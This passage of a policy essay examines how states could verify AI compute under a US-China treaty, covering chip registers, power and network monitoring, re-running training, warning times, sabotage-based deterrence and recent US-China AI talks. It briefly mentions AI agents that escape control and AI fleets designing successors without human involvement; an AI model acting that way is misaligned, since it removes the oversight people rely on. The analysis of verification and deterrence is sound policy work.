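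Software can look for signs of AI training in power use and other signals. Ansari reports that it has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a site runs 1,000 jobs a day, 10 of them training runs, and the software classifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs correctly. It would flag 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could use these alarms to decide what to look at next, but not to accuse anyone.

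Network traffic is a better way to tell training from inference. The chips in a conventional training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a group of chips running inference can work alone if it holds a complete copy of the model, with only questions coming in and text going out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside.

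At 1,000 tokens per second per chip and about 4 bytes per token, such a group sends out 0.5 megabytes of text per second. An update for a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. A link of 1 gigabit per second would carry the text using less than 1% of its capacity, but would take about 27 minutes to send one update. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking the cables, without seeing any code or data.

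The limit doesn't prevent training inside a group. A single group of 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so a treaty with the draft's limits would need smaller groups or additional checks. Training methods that need less communication are also improving. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

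Inspectors could examine the traffic instead of limiting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices inspected by both sides that record the data passing between chips. Analysts would check whether the recorded traffic is consistent with the work the owner declared. Inspectors would learn much more from taps than from a power meter, but how to analyse the traffic is still an open research problem.

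Records kept by the chips could be the most precise evidence. The H100 already has counters for its operations and memory use, but engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them, so they would be weak evidence against an owner who wanted to cheat. Protected counters would take up little space. One design that Ansari describes adds 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, which is at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. He suspects that the circuits would need more transistors to resist physical attacks.

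The remaining method is to repeat some of the work. During a training run, the owner regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data came next. An inspector would pick a few of the intervals between saved copies, start from the earlier weights, train on the same data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. For inference, the inspector would rerun a sample of questions. Small differences in the order of calculations can change a model's output, so the inspector's results might not exactly match even an honest owner's, and the two sides would have to agree on how to control for this.

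Re-running shows that the declared work is real, but not that it is all the work. For that, inspectors have to account for the chips' time:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − verified chip-hours.

The site's 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (20,000 × 24 × 30). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.9% of the total, so even if inspectors could explain 97% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 3% would be enough for a banned run. A run of 10²² FLOP takes only 0.02%. No plausible accounting could reliably detect a run that small at a site this big, so checking compliance with the draft's approval rule would depend mostly on other evidence, such as network limits or reports from staff.

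Inspectors would also need to know how long a declared job should take, since inefficient and exaggerated jobs both use more time than necessary. Baker and colleagues list this as another open problem.

### From chip use to useful output

The checks so far cover how many chips there are and whether they are training or serving a model, but national inference compute depends on how much useful output the chips deliver. In the earlier formula, N × a × u × r, the register supplies N, the number of chips. Monitoring their use gives a reasonable estimate of a, the share that is powered and free for inference, and power readings give a rough estimate of u, their utilisation. None of the draft's checks measures r, the number of tokens per second each chip produces on a reference model.

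Suppose inspectors confirm that the site has 20,000 chips, with 75% of them available for inference at 60% utilisation. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, the site produces 9 million tokens per second. If the owner installs software that doubles the rate per chip, it produces 18 million, but its entry in the register stays the same. The owner would still comply with the draft, which doesn't limit how much text an existing model may produce.

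Counting the text that leaves the building would not solve this, because a reasoning model's intermediate steps may never leave it and inspectors can't judge the quality of encrypted text.

A benchmark test would be better. Inspectors could choose 200 chips at random and have the owner run an agreed public model on them for an hour, at an agreed response time. At the rent of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, this would cost $400 plus staff time. But the test would only show that the chips can produce at least the measured output, as with a mobilisation exercise. If a treaty capped output, the owner would have a good reason to use slow software during the test.

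The draft's restrictions on research would probably make output per chip grow more slowly than it does now, so a chip count would remain a fair guide to output for longer. A treaty without those restrictions would need frequent new tests.

Research on verification has also concentrated on training. Ansari found that mechanisms for governing inference are almost entirely absent from the literature. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. OpenAI's measure is about inference, so a government that wanted to verify it would have less research to draw on.

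### What is ready and what is not

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. He based the ratings on his own judgement of published work, so secret government projects may be further along. The table combines some of his ratings with estimates from Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Number, type and owner of declared chips | Less than a year to set up (Scher and Thiergart) |
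| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are present | Ready now (Ansari) |
| Power metering | Whether the chips are busy or off | Ready now for coarse detection (Ansari) |
| Limits on network links | Whether a group of chips can join a larger training run | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Location, and possibly what the chips are running | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and fit (Scher and Thiergart) |
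| Re-running samples of training | Whether declared training happened as described | Needs research and development (Ansari) |
| Counters built into new chips | Total operations performed | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread (Ansari) |

Counting chips mostly requires permission, while checking in detail how they are used requires equipment that nobody has built. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. The estimated development times count from when the work is funded. More than a year after one set of these estimates appeared, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured the two leading designs or tested them against physical attacks.

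Adding a secure processor to existing chips would be faster than waiting for new ones, because the processor can be a simpler chip and owners wouldn't have to replace their hardware. But inspectors would have to reach every chip, so the register has to come first.

Baker and colleagues hope that combining six verification methods will make up for the weakness of each. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power. The others rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each method had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would detect it would be 98% for all six and 88% for the three that rely on people.

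The methods that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but they are unlikely to be independent, which makes the 88% less encouraging than it looks. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and probably makes spies harder to recruit. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, also expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until much more research is done.

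Their study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is far easier to verify than the use of the draft's clusters of 16. A treaty that used their methods would be more credible if it limited only very large training runs. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to be dangerous, so a limit that is easy to verify may be too high to prevent a disaster.

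### Secrets, tampering and cost

Companies would worry first about their secrets. For a training run that needs approval, the draft requires the owner to show inspectors all of its code and data, and to provide copies of the model on request. The draft also includes safeguards: inspectors see the data under supervision, the system logs their access, and they may not take any storage devices or data out of the building.

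Another article undermines these safeguards. It requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, and says that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Read literally, this would entitle each government to the training code of the other country's companies. The draft would need a clear exception for code and models before any leading AI company could support it.

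A better way to protect secrets is to let inspectors learn only the result of a check. The work could be re-run on a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together, and that would report only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted computer "a tall order", because each side has to believe that the other hasn't secretly altered it. Limits on network links avoid the problem, since inspectors never see what the chips are processing.

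Military and intelligence sites are harder to check because their owners may not want any monitoring, even if their computers have nothing to do with AI. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and colleagues accept that this could look unfair. It would also be a large concession, though probably an unavoidable one, because inspectors would know least about the computers that most worry a rival's defence ministry.

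Owners could tamper with any device that stays in their hands, but Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect. A company will usually comply if cheating costs more than compliance. A state can afford to attack individual chips in a laboratory, but attacking thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors who take chips away for examination might find the damage. He recommends that tampering should leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. He considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Each side would therefore want to examine the other's designs and test finished chips, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets.

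Some of the proposed devices could also switch chips off remotely, and the draft lists this among the methods inspectors may use. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable if one country controls the switch. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses it would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. A treaty that only needs to count chips could leave the switch out.

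The cost of inspection looks modest. Twenty resident inspectors at $300,000 a year each (invented but generous figures) would cost $6 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips could earn about $350 million a year in rent, so the inspectors would cost less than 2% of that. The larger expense comes from the rule that owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. A week with all 20,000 off would cost the owner $6.7 million in lost rent, more than a year of inspections. If the treaty took effect before the monitoring equipment was ready, the shutdowns could last much longer than a week.

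## How the measures would inform deterrence and arms control

A government might want figures on a rival's AI compute to judge how strong the rival is, to get warning of a build-up in a crisis, or to agree on a limit and check compliance with it. An estimate good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

### Judging a rival's strength

To compare countries in general terms, a defence ministry needs an estimate of each country's inference compute or, failing that, a count of its chips in H100-equivalents. Rough figures are enough. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while China had between 1.5 and 2.8 million, depending on how many chips smugglers had brought in. The American owners therefore had five to nine times as many, and few plans would change if the true ratio were five instead of nine.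 The figures can also be fairly old, since the ratio changes more slowly than the totals.

A better chip count would not show how much a lead in compute benefits a country. Pruet and colleagues ask whether such a lead brings decisively faster discoveries. That depends on how much science AI can do and how well institutions use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

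CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only has to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American one, so the national ratio is the wrong measure. CSIS put the largest American training runs at about 100,000 chips. If the 4.6 million chips it projected for China average 0.34 H100-equivalents each, as the H20s and Huawei's chips together do, China could match 100,000 H100s with 6% of its chips, 500,000 with 32%, and a million with 64%. The American lead in total chips would start to matter only at the largest scales. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, which a mix of smuggled and domestic chips could not supply.

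Clusters have since grown a lot. Colossus 2, the largest, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, equal to 45% of China's official total for September 2026. China's chips are spread across more than a thousand facilities with different owners and partly incompatible software, so combining nearly half of them to match Colossus 2 would be very difficult.

To apply the CSIS argument, a ministry would need to know how many linked chips the best-equipped rival developer can use, and how quickly the state could add more. Outsiders can estimate a known site's capacity to within a factor of about two, as at Horinger, but they may not know that the most important site exists. CSIS suggests that China might hide clusters in aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late. Analysts would expect to see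 power lines at a smelter but not a new row of chillers, so they would still have some chance of noticing a hidden cluster.

The argument about concentration applies mostly to training. Once two countries have models of similar quality, how much work each can do with them depends on its total national compute, because inference doesn't need all the chips in one place.

### Warning of a build-up

A ministry that fears a surprise cares less about a rival's total than about a sudden change in how the rival uses it. The relevant measure is compute mobilisation latency, and the information has to arrive well before that time is up:

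warning time = rival's latency − delay in noticing − time to decide on a response

China publishes its totals and chip designers report their sales about once a quarter, so 90 days is a reasonable delay. Suppose the ministry needs another 14 days to decide. The table uses the construction times and the invented redirection times from the section on latency.

| What the rival does | Latency | Warning time |
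|---|---|---|
| Builds a campus as quickly as OpenAI's partners did in Abilene | About 450 days | 346 days |
| Builds as quickly as xAI did in Memphis | 122 days | 18 days |
| Redirects existing chips without preparation | 30 days | None (74 days too late) |
| Redirects existing chips over prepared connections | 14 days | None (90 days too late) |

The available estimates can therefore give useful warning of most construction, but not of the redirection of existing chips. More frequent satellite images would shorten the delay in detecting new buildings, but they would not help much with redirection, because a data centre's cooling fans look the same from above when its chips are put to a different use.

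Indirect signs might help. If a government took over a large share of its country's chips, cloud customers would lose service and rental prices would jump. But both can also happen for ordinary commercial reasons. If such a sign gave three false alarms a year and never missed a real mobilisation, and a real one happened once in 20 years, only one alarm in 61 would be real. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of a false alarm in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

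New START reduced this kind of confusion by making each side notify the other when missiles moved. A similar rule could require notice before a government takes over more than an agreed number of commercial chips. A government planning a surprise would ignore the rule, but notices would still explain many false alarms.

### Gentle improvement and sudden jumps

How dangerous a build-up looks depends on what extra computing can achieve. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. As resources increase, AI capabilities improve gradually in one case and abruptly in the other, where a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. They imagine two countries. The leader in AI can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the other country, which is permanently behind, can either attack the leader's AI or wait.

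The inequality below is one way to put their reasoning into numbers. An attack makes sense for the weaker state only if

s × q × L > C,

where

- s is the chance that the attack stops the leader.
- q is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain the advantage the weaker state fears.
- L is the weaker state's loss if that happens.
- C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

Let C be 50, in arbitrary units. If AI improves gradually, the weaker state might lose 40 by falling further behind. Attacking would then be a mistake even if both the loss and the attack's success were certain. If AI improves abruptly, the loss might be 1,000. If the attack has an even chance of success, attacking then makes sense once q exceeds 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. The weaker state would therefore have a reason to strike first even if it thought the leader would probably fail.

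Smooth growth in computing can produce a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where some moves look attractive until the planner thinks far enough ahead to see the trap. If each step offers two choices, looking one step further doubles the work, so ten times the computing buys only about three more steps. Those extra steps usually matter little, but if a trap becomes visible only 12 steps ahead, a side that sees 13 steps can set it for a rival that sees 10.

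Their "spiky AI", which excels only in narrow areas, falls between the two cases. A weaker state might then have a great deal to fear from its rival's AI for cyber attacks, even if it had nothing to fear from the rival's AI in general. The rival's national compute total would not show whether its AI posed this kind of threat.

Both of OpenAI's measures mean different things depending on whether AI improves gently or can jump. If it improves gently, a large capacity gap is a long-term economic problem, and a short mobilisation time looks like ordinary preparedness. If it can jump, a large gap makes it more likely that the leader reaches the threshold first, which raises q. A short mobilisation time for the leader also takes away the weaker state's option of waiting. Suppose the weaker state needs 60 days to respond to a build-up. It can watch and decide later if the leader needs 300 days to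 mobilise, but it has to decide before the build-up starts if the leader needs only 14. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. A short mobilisation time on the weaker side could therefore make a first strike less likely by giving that side more time.

### Publishing the figures

Nobody knows which of the two cases is closer to the truth, so a state has to combine probabilities. Suppose the weaker state thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can jump and, if so, a 40% chance that the leader gets there first. Then q is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, just above the 10% at which an attack makes sense. If the leader publishes a credible figure for its computing power, whether that calms or alarms the weaker state depends on what it had assumed. If the figure is half what it had assumed, the 40% might fall to 20% and q to 6%. If the figure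 is twice what it had assumed, the 40% might rise to 80% and q to 24%.

This gives a leading state a reason to publish only when the figures are reassuring, and its rival could then read silence as a bad sign. A regular schedule, such as New START's twice-yearly data exchange, avoids this problem because neither side chooses when to publish. Pruet and colleagues warn that information can also do harm by making a state confident of victory over a rival, or by exposing a weakness that the rival can exploit.

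A published figure can also cause unwarranted alarm. CSIS estimates that the leading American laboratories had about 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, roughly 30 times China's target of 300 for the whole country. It rates each H100 at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chip's 8-bit peak when it can skip zeros. At the ordinary 16-bit peak, the same chips provide about 2,200 exaflops, or seven times the target. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the target appears to be in the 32-bit format. A Chinese official who accepted the factor of 30 would be much more worried than the hardware justifies.

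Learning more about AI could be more unsettling than any chip count. Pruet and colleagues suspect that uncertainty may have produced "a period of false stability", in which governments do nothing because they can't tell whether AI will upset their defences. In the example, convincing proof that AI can jump would raise q from 12% to 40%, even if no chips were added.

### Threatening to disable AI projects

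In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the abrupt case. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that races for dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project, so the threat alone gives it less reason to race.

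Under the proposal, states would make this threat orderly by agreeing in advance on an escalation ladder that runs from milder interference to severe attacks. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and discuss which projects they would not tolerate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names one such project, a huge fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation of AI without human involvement.

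The scheme places heavy demands on a state's intelligence services, which have to find a rival's large projects, track the chips, data centres and researchers involved, and tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. National inference compute helps them estimate the size of the threat but not make this distinction. AI systems that do research would run largely as inference, so even inspectors who could tell training from inference might not recognise a dangerous project. Mobilisation latency doesn't help much either, because an AI company can switch its own chips from serving customers to research in hours.

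Arnold criticises the scheme in AI Frontiers, arguing that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because new algorithms can matter as much. American officials and AI developers said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, although they had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly to observe, that it will happen in many laboratories, and that spying on a project is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

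Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think their scheme reduces the danger by giving states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair defence against the charge that the scheme makes matters worse, but a rival's projects would be no easier to see until inspections began.

A related dispute is over how quickly AI systems could improve themselves. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that it could happen within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If figures were published quarterly, a rival would see about four during a process that took a year, but a three-week process would probably be over before the next figure came out.

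Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt the premise. They note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI systems doing research at machine speed could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The disagreement is over which of the two limiting cases is right, and counting chips cannot resolve it.

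*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, raises another objection: the threat may not deter, because a state that halts its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. If a project is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of destroying it, stopping yields nothing, while carrying on yields 20 on average. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project. If protection costs 30 and the chance of sabotage is still 80%, carrying on loses 10 on average. The threat can therefore deter only if attacks remain likely to succeed against a well-defended project.

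Barnett and Scher (2025) worry about that condition in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect such a standoff to be stable only while states can both see and sabotage each other's projects. Security would therefore have to keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to make the AI industry more resilient. If this cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%, q in the earlier inequality would have to exceed 25% instead of 10% before an attack made sense. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation, since it suggests the owner means to carry on whatever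 others think.

The disagreement matters for any register of chips, because a list of every large data centre and its contents is also a list of targets. This is useful under the sabotage scheme because it keeps both sides exposed. A government that relied on resilience would want to report totals and keep the locations secret, but inspectors can't check a total without knowing where the data centres are.

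### Setting and checking a limit

Arms control limits require the most accurate estimates. A limit would most naturally apply to the number of chips on each country's territory, in H100-equivalents, rather than to token output, because new software can double a country's token output without any change that an inspector could see. An observer outside the country can prove a violation only if the bottom of the estimated range is above the limit.

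In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end, and the central estimate is about 1.4 times the lower end. If a treaty limited China to 3 million H100-equivalents, an American analyst could confidently allege a breach only once the lower end passed 3 million, which would put the central estimate at about 4.2 million. China could therefore exceed the limit by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as much as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, while the evidence remained ambiguous. Current estimates are too imprecise to verify such a limit without declarations and inspections.

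The figures would also have to be recent. If a country's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, it grows by about 27% in a quarter, so a country that was safely below the limit at one declaration could be above it by the next. The draft treaty's updates every 90 days seem about as infrequent as they could be and still work.

An undetected excess of 1.2 million matters less if AI improves gradually, because a limit that stops a country from tripling its stock is still valuable even if it can't stop a 40% excess. But if AI capabilities can jump, that excess might carry a country over the threshold.

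As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on computing allows more capability. Scher and colleagues cite a rate for training at which the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country held to a tenth of its rival's computing could match the rival's present capability in about two years without buying a chip. The rival would have improved as well, so the ratio between them would still mean much the same. A limit designed to preserve a balance can therefore survive progress in algorithms if both sides have access to it, but one designed to keep everyone below a dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. A limit of 3 million chips would have to drop to 1 million after a year and about 330,000 after two, which means scrapping or switching off two-thirds of the chips every year.

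The number of countries that must join an agreement depends on the same unknown threshold. Pruet and colleagues reason that if important capabilities need far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. An agreement between those two governments might then be enough. If the threshold is low, small groups could cross it, and a limit on national totals would not stop them.

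### Compute as a stand-in for harm

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy went wrong before it reached such questions. Officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, they argue, so compute, which is easy to count, gradually became the target. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, cited the dangers of cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

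Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had specified the harm that US chip export controls were meant to prevent, officials could change the controls without showing that the danger had changed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that rationed chip exports by country. Within four months a new administration announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than China could previously buy legally, in return for a share of the revenue.

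Dangerous systems can also be small. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on devices about 14 times less powerful than an H200. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 100,000 such devices would add only about 7,000 H100-equivalents to a national total. That is less than a tenth of Horinger, though the devices might matter more than Horinger on a battlefield.

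Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what somebody intends to do with a system or what the system can already do. They would keep compute limits but derive them from tests of harm. Independent testers would check, for instance, whether a model can write working code for a cyber attack, and on what hardware. If a cluster of mid-range chips were enough, the Commerce Department would lower its export threshold.

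Their tests would be a better basis for domestic rules than a fixed threshold for computing operations. They would be harder to use in agreements between rivals, because the tests need access to the models and the proposed laboratory would belong to the American government. China would be very unlikely to send its best models there, and the Pentagon would be just as unlikely to send its own to China.

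Defenders of compute limits, including Hendrycks and colleagues, answer that compute remains a good guide to what the most capable systems can do. Pruet and colleagues report that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010, and that performance improved steadily along the way. The groups that first reached important capabilities also used enormous computing resources. DeepSeek's R1, the usual counterexample, is weaker than it seems because it builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The H800 computes about as fast as the H100, so the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave undeclared would need roughly 20 years to do the same work.

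Small military models show that a compute limit can't cover every dangerous use of AI. New START was worth having even though it didn't cover artillery, but its negotiators knew which weapons they wanted to limit. A government proposing a cap on national compute would have to explain what the cap was meant to prevent, and a general fear of the other side's economic growth would be a poor basis for a treaty.

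### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing in their public statements suggests that they have discussed counting chips. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested at the time that leaving American chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That would probably make the talks easier to hold, but it would also remove the subject most closely related to counting compute.

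In September the two leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the subject as AI's risks and benefits. The announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom.

On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).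 None of these descriptions of the dialogue includes an exchange of compute data.

A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents needs some of the same groundwork as a compute register. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. For a compute register, the United States would have to collect figures from its companies before it had a national total to exchange. China already publishes its total, so the US government would have more to do.

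VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Calls to slow AI down have not produced an exchange either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company might learn how many chips it uses, but the promise does not oblige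 anyone to share that number with any government, domestic or foreign.
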